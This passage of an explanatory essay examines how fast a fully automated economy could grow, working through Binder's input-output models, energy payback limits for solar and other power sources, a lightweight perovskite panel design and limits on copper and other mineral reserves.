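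Preventing this would require little energy. Lacki finds that a collector could correct its path by reflecting sunlight, which exerts a slight push. Even a collector weighing a tonne per square metre could change its speed by 0.14 kilometres per second over a thousand years. Making a slightly oval orbit circular again takes a change of about 0.3 kilometres per second, and Jupiter's disturbances take tens of thousands of years to build up, so even this heavy collector would have time to correct its orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would weigh about 250 times less per square metre, so they could steer much faster. Collectors might also catch one another with tethers as they passed and swing apart on corrected paths. Robots could turn wreckage into new collectors, though sunlight would blow the finest dust away.

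These remedies depend on reliable guidance, machines that promptly remove dead collectors, and agreement among owners about who may use which orbit, which is partly a matter of space law. A small swarm could survive a lapse in any of these for years. If a complete swarm lost guidance and its orbits became disordered, its operators might have only days to regain control.

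## How fast factories could build more factories

The case for an industrial explosion depends on how long a complete set of mines, power stations and factories would take to build another. Davidson and Hadshar's rough estimate was about a year. Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives a more detailed estimate using input-output tables, the national accounts that show what each industry buys from the others. Binder trained as a physicist and works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He published the series on a web forum without peer review and wrote its appendices with heavy help from AI.

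### An economy with two industries

The method is easiest to follow in an imaginary economy that makes only machines and buildings, with free robot labour. Producing one machine a year takes half a machine and half a building as capital. Producing one building a year takes one machine. Suppose the economy makes m machines and b buildings a year, reinvests all of them, and grows at the same rate g in every part. Its output must then exactly cover the new capital that both industries need:

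m = g(½m + b)

b = g(½m)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives g² + g − 2 = 0, whose only positive solution is g = 1. The economy grows at a continuous rate of 1 per year, doubles every 0.69 years (about eight months), and makes two machines for every building.

Suppose an economy makes 200 machines and 100 buildings a year. Its machine factories need 100 machines and 100 buildings as capital, and its construction firms need another 100 machines. The economy therefore makes as many machines and buildings in a year as it needs for its entire capital stock.

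This is the economy's Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest it can grow if it reinvests all its output and its methods stay the same. The economy reaches this rate only if it makes things in the right proportions. If it needed 150 machines and 50 buildings as capital to make 100 of each a year, that mix of output would let it grow at only 100/150, or 0.67 per year, and most of the new buildings would stand empty.

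Real industries also use up materials and wear out their equipment. If a tenth of all machines and buildings wore out each year, the growth rate in the example would fall from 1 to 0.9. Binder includes both effects for 398 American industries:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. Ax is the materials and services industries use up, such as the steel in a car. Dx is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment industries need to grow. Solving the equations together gives the highest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it. The data come from the 2017 tables and records of about $34 trillion of capital, including public roads, water systems and power companies.

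### From free labour to construction delays

If labour cost nothing and plants ran the same hours as today, the American economy could grow at 0.61 per year and double in 1.1 years. It grows far more slowly now because, as Binder notes in an article for AI Frontiers, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

To account for the cost of robots and computers, Binder adds one industry that makes robot bodies and another that runs data centres. He assumes that a $30,000 robot working round the clock replaces four people who cost $70,000 a year each. An eight-chip AI server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, does the thinking of 130 workers. Replacing a dollar of yearly wages for manual work therefore takes only about 10 cents' worth of robot and 5 cents' worth of computing equipment, so adding these costs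 reduces the growth rate only slightly, to 0.56.

The computing cost is very uncertain because it depends on an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second would match a human brain, the middle of a range spanning four orders of magnitude. Sharma's figure for the brain was ten times higher. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the growth rate falls to 0.33 a year and doubling takes 2.1 years.

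Longer working hours have a larger effect. Many American plants stand idle at night and at weekends. If they all ran round the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance, the economy could grow at 0.79 per year. If they never stopped, it could grow at 1.26. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two. These figures assume that equipment wears out with age. If it wore out in proportion to use, the rates would fall by roughly 0.03 and 0.09 respectively.

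Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because materials tied up in a half-built factory could have been helping to make more capital elsewhere. Suppose capital would grow at rate r if it started work at once, but takes τ years to start. The actual growth rate g is then given by

g = r · e^(−gτ)

If r is 1, a six-month delay lowers g to 0.70 and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.43. Delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. With a two-year delay, doubling r to 2 raises g only from 0.43 to 0.60.

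Binder assumes an average delay of one month between committing materials and finishing equipment, and six months for buildings. A six-month average corresponds to a construction project of about a year, because builders commit materials gradually, adding the last ones shortly before the building is finished. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

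The table adds his assumptions one at a time. The third row doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel extraction, to allow for poorer ores and for replacing fossil fuels.

| Growth rate per year | Today's hours | Round the clock, with maintenance stops | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at a price | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
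| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| **Doubling time with all of these** | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

Even if the average delay before buildings start work rose to two years, which implies four-year construction projects, the round-the-clock economy would still double in about 17 months. This estimate leaves aside the costlier mining.

However, the allowance for replacing fossil fuels looks too small. Binder separately estimates that a round-the-clock economy running entirely on solar power and batteries could grow at 0.45 per year, and one running on nuclear power at 0.50. Both estimates use costs projected for 2030 and leave out construction delays, so they are comparable to the table's figure of 0.70. An industry that gave up fossil fuels would therefore take about a year and a half to double even if it could build everything instantly, unless it had something better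 than today's solar equipment. The fourth part of the series proposes much lighter equipment.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital figures look unreliable. The rates for the other 16 countries range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The rate for the United States is also 0.54, a little below the 0.61 from the detailed tables. The result is therefore not a quirk of American statistics, but the check cannot reveal a flaw in the method itself, because Binder used the same method for every country.

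### Factories without people

All these figures assume that robots work in factories designed for human workers. In the third part of the series, Binder removes offices, shops and services such as staff catering, which an automated firm would no longer need. He also takes 10 per cent off the cost of factories and vehicles, since they would not need washrooms, car parks or driver's cabs. The growth rate rises from 0.68 to 0.88 per year, which means doubling in about nine and a half months.

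The starting figure of 0.68 is higher than the 0.59 in the table mainly because this calculation leaves out the more expensive mining. It also uses separate construction delays for each industry and assumes that AI shortens them to the fastest anyone has demonstrated, with no time lost to permits. The improvement from 0.68 to 0.88 is more reliable than the final figure.

Binder's central estimate in this part is higher still, at between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. It depends on further changes in how industry works, such as building cheaper machines that wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a tiny part of the total stock, so the extra material that makes it durable would be better used to build more machines. However, Binder's limits on how far this could go are engineering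 guesses by the AI system Claude, not based on measurements.

Another change is to return to older methods. American firms have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per tonne of steel. If robot labour were cheap, a 1947 steelworks with 50 workers and little equipment could be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and far more equipment. This shift to machinery is why the free-labour growth rate of American industry has more than halved since 1947. Binder let his model choose methods from five different years, but only for goods he could compare in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. Together with removing offices and the like, this gave a growth rate of 1.12 per year. Nobody has tried running a 1947 steelworks with robots, but this estimate rests on better evidence than the guesses about durability.

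A reader of the third part had done a similar calculation for a single machine shop and also found a doubling time of about a year. He then cut this to about five weeks on paper, mainly by making everything five times smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. Ovens and electric motors are exceptions, and the tiny shops would eventually have to make full-sized goods. Still, the calculation shows that the size of the machines could matter as much as their number.

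### Getting there from today's economy

An economy could not reach its Von Neumann rate as soon as robots became available, because today's economies make the wrong mix of goods. The United States produces a lot of housing, medical care and restaurant meals but relatively few of the things factories are made from.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
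| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Basic metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

In the second part of the series, Binder calculates the fastest route from the first column to the second. He imagines a planner who continuously chooses how much to invest in each of 71 industries, while keeping consumption and foreign trade at their present levels. Whatever product the planner eventually wants, such as electricity or shoes, the quickest way to get a lot of it is to expand machinery, metals and construction first and switch to the final product near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because the planner is like a driver who goes out of the way to join a motorway.

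Output of machinery and metals could double within months, partly because the United States now makes so little of them. Energy takes the longest to double of the important industries. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare output to redirect towards it, and power stations need a lot of capital relative to what they produce. Binder therefore uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity and gas, to measure the size of the whole economy.

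| Scenario | First doubling of energy output | Next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Today's hours, no delays | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Round the clock, no delays | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Round the clock, half-year delays | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Round the clock, one-year delays | 5.6 years | 2.2 years |

The second doubling is faster because by then the economy has most of the machinery it needs. A first doubling of about four years fits the "few years" in Davidson and Hadshar's appendix better than the one year in their main text. A slower first doubling also means waste heat becomes a serious problem later. With half-year delays, the world would reach one petawatt in a little over ten years instead of under six.

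Tearing down existing buildings and machines for their parts would save a few months at most. Much of the country's capital is housing, which is of little use for building factories, and people are still using most of the rest.

Binder also tried a much simpler model, in which investors pay for a separate automated industry that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 per cent of national output each year, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1 per cent. Cutting the funding 130-fold adds only seven years because the automated industry soon pays for nearly all its own growth. Cautious funding would therefore delay such an industry much less than a slow replication rate would.

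Starting from the American economy may make the first doubling look slower than it would be elsewhere. The United States imports many of its machines and metals, but in the model, all additional supplies must come from domestic factories. China makes about half the world's steel, so its economy would start closer to the fastest-growing mix.

The early years of the round-the-clock model can be partly checked against forecasts of robot production. In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions after eight. Binder compares this with research by Epoch AI, which he says found 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030 if demand surges, but Denain and Rivière's range was 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, three years after such a surge. If production was doubling every year at that point, the total number built would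 be about 1.4 times the yearly rate, or 7 to 14 million. A year later, four years after the surge, the total would be 14 to 29 million, a range that includes Binder's 20 million.

The agreement suggests that the model does not start with an impossible number of robots. However, Denain and Rivière's estimate starts from a rush of orders, while Binder's starts from an economy that can already automate everything.

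### Testing the model

Binder asks how fast industry could grow after full automation, so his tables are not evidence about whether full automation will happen. When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, he similarly argued that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is.

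Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder assumes that people freed from other work could take over any tasks that machines cannot do. In AI Frontiers, he calculates that if one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But office workers would have to become electricians, for example, and live near the new factories. The need for retraining would not stop the growth, but it could easily slow the first doubling, when experienced builders and technicians would be scarcest.

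Binder also claims that no combination of scarce resources and construction delays could bring a fully automated economy back to ordinary growth of a few per cent a year. For delays, the formula for g supports him. The average delay would have to be about 110 years to reduce growth from 0.79 per year to 3 per cent. An average delay of a little over four years would be enough to keep growth below the 30 per cent a year that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. Some mines and nuclear plants take at least that long to build today, but ordinary machinery does not. The formula covers only inputs that industry can make for itself, so it leaves out land shortages and governments that refuse permits.

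The planner is a less realistic assumption. Binder's planner knows every industry's needs years ahead and never builds a factory that turns out to be useless. Real investors would have to guess which parts would run short, and would sometimes guess wrong. Input-output tables have a good record in ordinary planning. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed them, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of per cent. But the economy he was forecasting still looked much like the old one, whereas Binder's has 16 times the share of machinery.

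China's boom gives a rough idea of how much slower real growth can be than a model predicts. Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. For years China invested more than 40 per cent of its output and could move vast numbers of farm workers into factories, yet its economy took about seven years to double. Much of that investment went into flats, offices and railways for people, which an automated industry would need far less of, and the workers needed training. These differences probably explain a large part of the gap, but some of it may come from waste and poor coordination, which Binder's model leaves out.

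Another weakness is that the model's averages can hide shortages of particular machines. The tables list 398 industries, but their capital requirements are based on only about 70 broader groups. Chip factories, which are among the most expensive ever built, get the average for all computer and electronics manufacturing. The model also lets any industry expand if others supply enough equipment of the right general kind. But advanced chips depend on particular machines, above all the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and other kinds of equipment cannot replace them.

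A reader of the first part objected that cutting-edge chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital an automated economy would need, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. He added that if chip factories were slow to build, the economy could compensate by building more of them in advance. He conceded that he had not studied the question in detail and that the problem might be "hidden within a larger sector". The reader still doubted that huge spending could quickly expand such a complex industry, and thought chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling if not at the first. Someone else suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up, and that older designs might be much easier.

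Binder partly answers the objection in the third part of the series, where he gives chip factories their own delays. These include time to bring a finished plant up to full production and about 90 days to process each silicon wafer, which he assumes AI could cut to a third. The delays hardly change the overall growth rate. But he leaves out waiting lists for equipment because he considers them a queue of orders rather than the time it takes to make something. This is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded all its suppliers. During the first few doublings, however, a shortage of lithography machines would show up as a long queue.

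How much a delay in making lithography machines would matter depends on how many AI chips it takes to replace a worker. On Binder's central estimate, about 10 million of today's chips could do the thinking of the entire American workforce. At the top of the range of estimates for the brain's computing power, it would take about a billion. He accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher than he assumes could strongly slow growth, though he expects such costs to fall. If 10 million chips were enough, a delay of a few years would be a nuisance, but if a billion were needed, the whole economy's growth could depend on how quickly the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, could produce them.

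## How fast a power system could build more of itself

A shortage of chips might hold back an automated economy after a few doublings, but a shortage of energy could hold it back from the start. Every new mine, smelter and robot needs power, and making solar panels and power stations takes energy too. The energy that goes into making a material or device is its embodied energy. A power system's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as its own embodied energy.

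### The payback limit

Suppose it takes E joules to build the equipment that supplies one more watt. If a system delivering P watts put all its power into construction, it would add P/E watts every second. A watt is one joule per second, so E joules per watt is the same as E seconds, which is the payback time T. The growth rate g therefore cannot exceed one divided by the payback time:

g ≤ 1/T

If a power system took one year to produce the energy needed to build it, it could grow at a continuously compounded rate of at most 100% per year, so doubling would take at least eight months. If half its power went to homes and other uses, doubling would take twice as long. Free labour and free machines would not shorten these times, because the system would still have to produce the energy for its own construction.

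A small industry can grow faster than this limit for a while by drawing energy from the economy around it, as solar power did for decades. Louwen, van Sark and colleagues (2016), in *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance*, found that solar capacity had grown by 45 per cent a year since 1975. In 1992, panels took about five years to produce as much energy as was used to make them, which put the limit at 20 per cent a year. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University calculated that around 2008 the industry was using 75 per cent more energy than its panels produced, and that it probably became a net producer only in 2012, according to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013). An economy made up entirely of self-replicating industry would have no outside source of energy except the fuels still in the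 ground.

*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) estimates that today's solar panels take about a year, depending on location, to generate as much energy as it took to make them. In the fourth part of his series, Binder estimates 1.6 years for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from large solar farms. Part of the difference arises because studies of solar panels usually count a panel's output as the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, whereas Binder counts only the electricity.

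Binder calculates payback times for other industries in the same way. The steel industry's payback time is how long it must run to make all the steel needed to duplicate it, including the steel in its suppliers' equipment. For these figures, Binder assumes that robots do all the work and factories run round the clock.

| Industry | Payback time with today's fuels | Payback time with electricity from solar farms |
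|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Data centres | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Fastest doubling of the whole economy** | 7 months | 17 months |

Energy has the longest payback time in both columns, but it matters far more in the second, which covers solar. An economy running on today's solar farms would take at least 13 months to double even if energy were its only constraint, so energy accounts for most of the 17 months it would take with every constraint included. With today's fuels, the energy limit alone would allow a doubling every four weeks, but the whole economy would take seven months. It would still take five and a half months if energy were free, because machine tools and steel would then limit its growth.

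### Using less material

Using less energy for each kilogram of material would shorten the payback time, but chemistry limits how far this can go. Iron ore is iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes at least the Gibbs free energy of the reaction, whatever the method.

For iron and aluminium, two of the most important metals, the best plants already use only about twice this minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. Getting closer usually requires building extra equipment to recover heat. Copper's usual ore contains sulphur, and burning off the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal requires. Copper still takes a lot of energy to produce because miners must crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

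Therefore, even a superintelligent engineer could not make steel from ore with a tenth of today's energy. But it might design equipment that needs a tenth of the steel, and Binder's design relies almost entirely on such savings.

Binder worked out the panel's design with Claude's help, extending his idea that a rapidly growing industry has little use for durable equipment. Most of an ordinary solar panel's weight is glass and metal that protect it for 25 years, but Binder's panel has to last only one year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a normal panel, and robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick catches nearly all the usable light. One layer absorbs visible light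 and the other absorbs infrared.

In a sunny place, such a film would deliver an average of about 40 watts per square metre and embody about 4 million joules. It would repay that energy in 28 hours. The rest of the system adds much more:

- Copper cables collect the power, and converters raise its voltage.
- Bare aluminium conductors on steel pylons carry the power to the factories.
- Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They turn iron ore into metal as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. They return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium-ion batteries, but embody roughly a tenth as much energy for the same capacity.

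The table gives the payback time for a system that stores half a day's power and sends it 1,000 kilometres.

| Part | With today's processes | At the chemical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Batteries | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| **Total** | **10.4 days** | **3.4 days** |

Moving the power takes more energy than collecting it. With today's processes, the payback time would be 4.3 days if the factories stood beside the panels and 28 days if they were 3,000 kilometres away. Over long distances, the batteries save more energy than it takes to make them. Without them, the payback time would be 12.3 days at 1,000 kilometres and 43 days at 3,000, because the line would have to carry a whole day's power in the daylight hours. Losses rise with the square of the current, so the line would need about two and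 a half times as much conductor.

### Counting the factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling every seven days, but this calculation leaves out the energy needed to build smelters, film plants and other factories. Normally that energy is small per unit of output, because a smelter runs for decades. But in an industry growing at rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old and has produced little so far.

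An aluminium smelting cell shows the effect. In Binder's design, building a cell takes as much energy as goes into the aluminium it makes in 16 days. If power doubled every 13 days, the average cell would have been running for only about 19 days, so counting the energy used to build the cells would nearly double the energy needed for each tonne of aluminium.

Adding up all 36 processes in this way gives

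g(T₀ + Kg) = 1

Here T₀ = 10.4 days is the payback time without factories, and K = 154 days² measures how much energy the factories embody. The solution is g = 0.054 per day, so the system doubles every 13 days.

Binder then adds delays. Refining copper takes about a week, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Most factories take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest take up to five because their furnace linings crack if heated too quickly. These delays raise the shortest doubling time to 16 days. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days even without these delays.

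The factory construction times are the least believable part of this calculation, because Claude estimated them and they are far shorter than anyone has achieved for a large plant. But longer construction times would increase the doubling time less than one might expect. If every factory took 168 days to build, as Tesla's in Shanghai did, the same equations would give a doubling time of about 32 days.

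That result is only an energy limit, and it leaves out much of what could slow growth. To double every 32 days with factories that took 168 days to build, the industry would need about 38 factories under construction for each one already working. The equations include the energy for those factories but leave out the cranes, machine tools and robots. Binder does not claim that the whole economy could double in 16 days. He thinks that mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but that robots, vehicles and chips might, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

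The design gives much stronger support to a more modest conclusion, that relying on sunlight need not slow the growth of a fully automated economy, provided something roughly like this system can be built. Even if the panels, batteries and factories all took ten times as much energy to build as Binder estimates, the energy limit would still allow a doubling in under three months. Today's kinds of factory could not double that fast even with unlimited energy.

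### What could go wrong with the design

Nobody has made panels like these in quantity. Philipps and Warmuth report laboratory efficiencies of 26.9 per cent for perovskite cells and up to 35 per cent for perovskite on silicon, so the 25 per cent that Binder assumes is plausible. Durability is less certain, because moisture, heat and light damage perovskites, and Binder relies on coatings a few thousandths of a millimetre thick to protect them for a year.

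PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), which describes an annual industry roadmap, reports that manufacturers expect to mass-produce silicon-based tandem panels from around 2027. Commercial use of these panels would show how long the new cells last on silicon wafers, but not whether they can survive a year in plastic film.

A shorter panel life would do little harm during rapid growth. If power doubled every 16 days, about 98 per cent of the panels would be less than three months old, so few would have had time to fail. Panel life would matter much more once growth slowed.

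The batteries depend on a catalyst of iron, nitrogen and carbon that helps them take in oxygen. Researchers have run it for hundreds of hours, but a year has 8,760. Doubts about its durability are less serious than those about the panels, because simpler catalysts would reduce the share of stored energy the batteries return only from 55 to about 50 per cent.

Wind would be harder to withstand. A gale of 30 metres per second pushes against an upright square metre with a force equal to the weight of about 55 kilograms. The force on film lying flat would be much smaller, but only 11 grams of steel staples per square metre would be holding it down. Farmers already cover fields with similar film to control weeds, so the idea is not absurd, though their film doesn't have to carry current.

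The batteries also cover only the night. Storing a week's power to get through long cloudy spells would raise the payback time from 10 days to about 36. Some factories could stop in bad weather, but aluminium smelting cells freeze solid after several hours without power. The system would work best in deserts near the equator.

Replacing all the equipment every year would take little energy but a great deal of material. Once growth stopped, rebuilding the equipment would use only about 3 per cent of the energy it produced. But a system supplying today's 20 TW would discard about a billion tonnes of equipment a year, mostly batteries and pylons. That would include some 50 million tonnes of plastic film and over a million tonnes of lead, which is toxic and could leak from torn panels. A civilisation that had finished expanding would have good reason to switch to longer-lasting equipment. Even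 one set of panels supplying much more than 100 TW would need more of some rare elements than known reserves contain.

### Solar power in 2026

Solar power has grown quickly. The world installed about 690 GW of panels in 2025, bringing the total to 2.96 TW, according to Solarserver's *IEA-PVPS-Bericht* (2026). Those figures are for full sun. On average, panels produce about 0.4 TW, which is roughly 12 per cent of the world's electricity and 2 per cent of the 20 TW of primary energy that people use.

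Growth then stalled. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 GW of new panels in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025 by its own lower count. The analysis firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it forecast in August. The main cause is a Chinese reform that makes solar farms sell their power on the open market, where it earns much less. BloombergNEF also thinks several large markets are nearing saturation, so solar farms must switch off for more hours to avoid overloading the grid. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) also cites policy changes in the United States and Pakistan as causes. The IEA expects growth to resume in 2027 but forecasts additions of only 632 GW in 2030, about the same as in 2025.

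Factories can already make more solar panels than the market buys. PV Tech reports that they could make over 1,200 GW of solar cells a year by the end of 2025, enough to increase the world's installed capacity by about 40 per cent in one year, but they shipped only 706 GW of panels. This gap reflects the limits of today's electricity markets more than any limit on production. An automated industry that built its own factories next to its own panels would always have a use for the power.

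Prices and embodied energy have both fallen as production has grown, but at different speeds.

| What falls | Fall with each doubling | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Price of panels, 1975–2014 | 20% | Louwen and colleagues |
| Price of panels, 1976–2025 | 26% | PV Tech |
| Price of panels | 26.7% | Philipps and Warmuth |
| Energy needed to make a solar system | 12–13% | Louwen and colleagues |

The last row matters most for the payback limit. At that rate, the embodied energy of a solar system takes about five doublings to halve, compared with just over two for the price of panels. Making more of today's panels would therefore shorten the payback time slowly. Cutting it from a year to ten days would take about 26 doublings, so Binder's design requires a new kind of panel.

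The physicist Casey Handmer is much more optimistic about ordinary solar. In *China is killing the US on energy*, an interview with the podcaster Patel, he predicted that most large data centres starting construction in 2027 would run mainly on solar power. Handmer has a business interest in cheap solar electricity. He founded and runs Terraform Industries, which is developing a way to turn electricity into synthetic fuel, and he advises companies planning data centres.

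Handmer argues that electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI model, so companies will choose whatever power they can get soonest. Gas turbines are sold out until about 2030. Lenders hesitate to pay for more turbine factories, which must earn money for 20 years while solar panels and batteries keep getting cheaper. Large users could avoid crowded grids by installing their own panels and batteries.

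His learning rate looks too high. He has the price falling by 43 per cent per doubling, well above all the measured rates in the table. Over ten doublings, panels would become about 275 times cheaper at his rate but only 20 times cheaper at 26 per cent. He also dismissed forecasts that demand would soon level off, but it fell in 2026. However, forecasters have badly underestimated solar power before. Louwen and colleagues cite IEA forecasts from 2014 of 0.6 to 1.4 TW by 2040, and the world had twice the higher figure by 2025.

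### Other sources of power

Fossil fuels, fission, fusion and deep geothermal heat could each supply some of the power for an industrial explosion. The table compares them with solar power. The last column includes the heat released when somebody uses the electricity.

| Source | Time to build a large plant | Fuel | New heat per watt of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | About a year | Sunlight | 0–1.4 W |
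| Coal and gas | 2–5 years | About 80 years at today's rate of use | 1.7–3 W, plus greenhouse gases |
| Fission | 4–10 years or more | Uranium, far more useful with breeder reactors | About 3 W |
| Fusion | Nobody has built one | Deuterium from seawater and, in most designs, lithium | About 3 W |
| Deep geothermal | A few years | Heat stored in rock | About 7 W |

Fossil fuels are the obvious choice for the first doublings, since the mines, wells and power stations already exist and produce as much energy as was put into them within weeks. But if people doubled their use of coal, oil and gas every year, known reserves would run out in less than six years. Burning all those reserves would add very roughly 1.5 to 2 °C of warming through carbon dioxide alone.

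Fission's main weakness is construction time. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) finds that long construction times limit how fast a technology can grow, however quickly each plant earns back its cost. Suppose a reactor generates the energy used to build it in one year of operation, but takes six years to build, with its materials committed an average of three years before it starts operating. The formula for delays in the previous section then gives nuclear power a doubling time of two years at best, compared with eight months if construction were instant.

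Reactors have often taken longer than six years to build. Those finished in the past decade took nine or ten years on average, and the two newest American ones, at Vogtle in Georgia, took over ten. But China usually takes five to seven years, and Japan built two large reactors in about four years each in the 1990s. Robots working round the clock might build them faster, though concrete would still need time to set and regulators would want to inspect the welds.

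Fuel is a smaller problem for fission, but only with breeder reactors, which turn the common form of uranium into fuel. Known uranium resources would last over a century at present rates of use, but about two years if ordinary reactors supplied 20 TW of electricity. Breeder reactors could extract at least 60 times as much energy from the same uranium, but few countries have run large ones.

Deep geothermal plants pump water through hot rock several kilometres down. They may be quicker to build than reactors, since much of the work is drilling. In 2025 the American company Fervo Energy drilled a 4.8-kilometre well in 16 days, and planned to start supplying power from a 100-megawatt plant in Utah in 2026. The rock holds a great deal of heat but releases it slowly, and at the temperatures Fervo uses, only about 15 per cent becomes electricity. Generating one terawatt would therefore require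 cooling some 850 cubic kilometres of rock by 100 °C each year. The plants would also release about 7 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, so on a large scale they would warm the planet faster than reactors.

Fusion is the furthest from use. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel. By 2025 it had raised the output to about four times the laser energy, but the lasers drew far more energy from the grid than the reaction released. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is not due to run on its full fuel mixture until 2039. Private companies have set earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to start its test reactor, SPARC, in 2027, and Helion has promised to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. AI may help researchers meet such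 dates, but even after a prototype worked, supplying 20 TW would require building 20,000 one-gigawatt plants.

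## Whether minerals would run out

Any of these power sources would need steel, copper and many scarcer elements, and so would the factories that used the power. Earth's crust holds far more of every common industrial metal than the first few doublings of industry would require. But most of it is scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting it would take enormous amounts of energy and machinery.

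### What reserves measure

Reserves are the minerals that companies could extract at a profit when the count is made. Resources also include known deposits that are too poor to mine today and deposits that geologists expect to find. Crustal abundance is an element's average share of the crust. For copper it is about 0.003 per cent, so the top kilometre of rock under the world's land holds roughly 11 trillion tonnes.

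The US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) describes mineral reserves as a working inventory. Drilling is expensive, so companies prove only as much ore as their business needs. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since extracted 712 million tonnes, yet reserves are now 3.5 times as large as they were then. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, puts them at 980 million tonnes and mine production in 2025 at 23 million. Dividing reserves by production gives 43 years, which people often mistake for the time left before copper runs out.

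The 43-year estimate would be far too long if industry grew quickly. If copper mining doubled every year, today's reserves would last just under five years. Flanagan puts the copper in identified deposits, including reserves, at about 1.5 billion tonnes, and the copper in undiscovered deposits at 3.5 billion. Even all 5 billion tonnes would last only a little over seven years at that growth rate.

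### Poorer ore

Ore grade is the fraction of mined rock that is the wanted metal. If the grade is G, producing a tonne of metal takes at least 1/G tonnes of ore. For copper, at today's average grade of about 0.5 per cent, that is 200 tonnes. Halving the grade doubles the amount of rock that miners must dig, haul and crush. Smelting costs hardly change, because mills first turn the ore into a concentrate of about 30 per cent copper, whatever the original grade.

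Binder assumes that the mining equipment needed per tonne of metal rises in proportion to 1/G. He cites Fizaine and Court, who compared 34 metals and found that energy use along the whole supply chain rises more slowly, as 1/G^0.6. He also cites Koppelaar and Koppelaar, who found that energy use in mining and milling alone rises faster than 1/G, because poor ore also needs finer grinding. The table gives Binder's estimates for copper, with Fizaine and Court's relationship applied in the last column.

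| Size of economy | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining equipment per tonne (today = 1) | Energy per tonne, whole chain (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 200 t | 1 | 1 |
| Twofold | 0.37% | 270 t | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Fivefold | 0.25% | 400 t | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Tenfold | 0.15% | 670 t | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The last row is the most doubtful. Binder says nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. If so, nine more copies of today's economy would need 7.2 billion tonnes, well above the USGS total. A common industry estimate is that only two-thirds is still in use, which would lower the requirement to 4.8 billion tonnes. Even this smaller amount would take almost every deposit geologists know of or expect to find.

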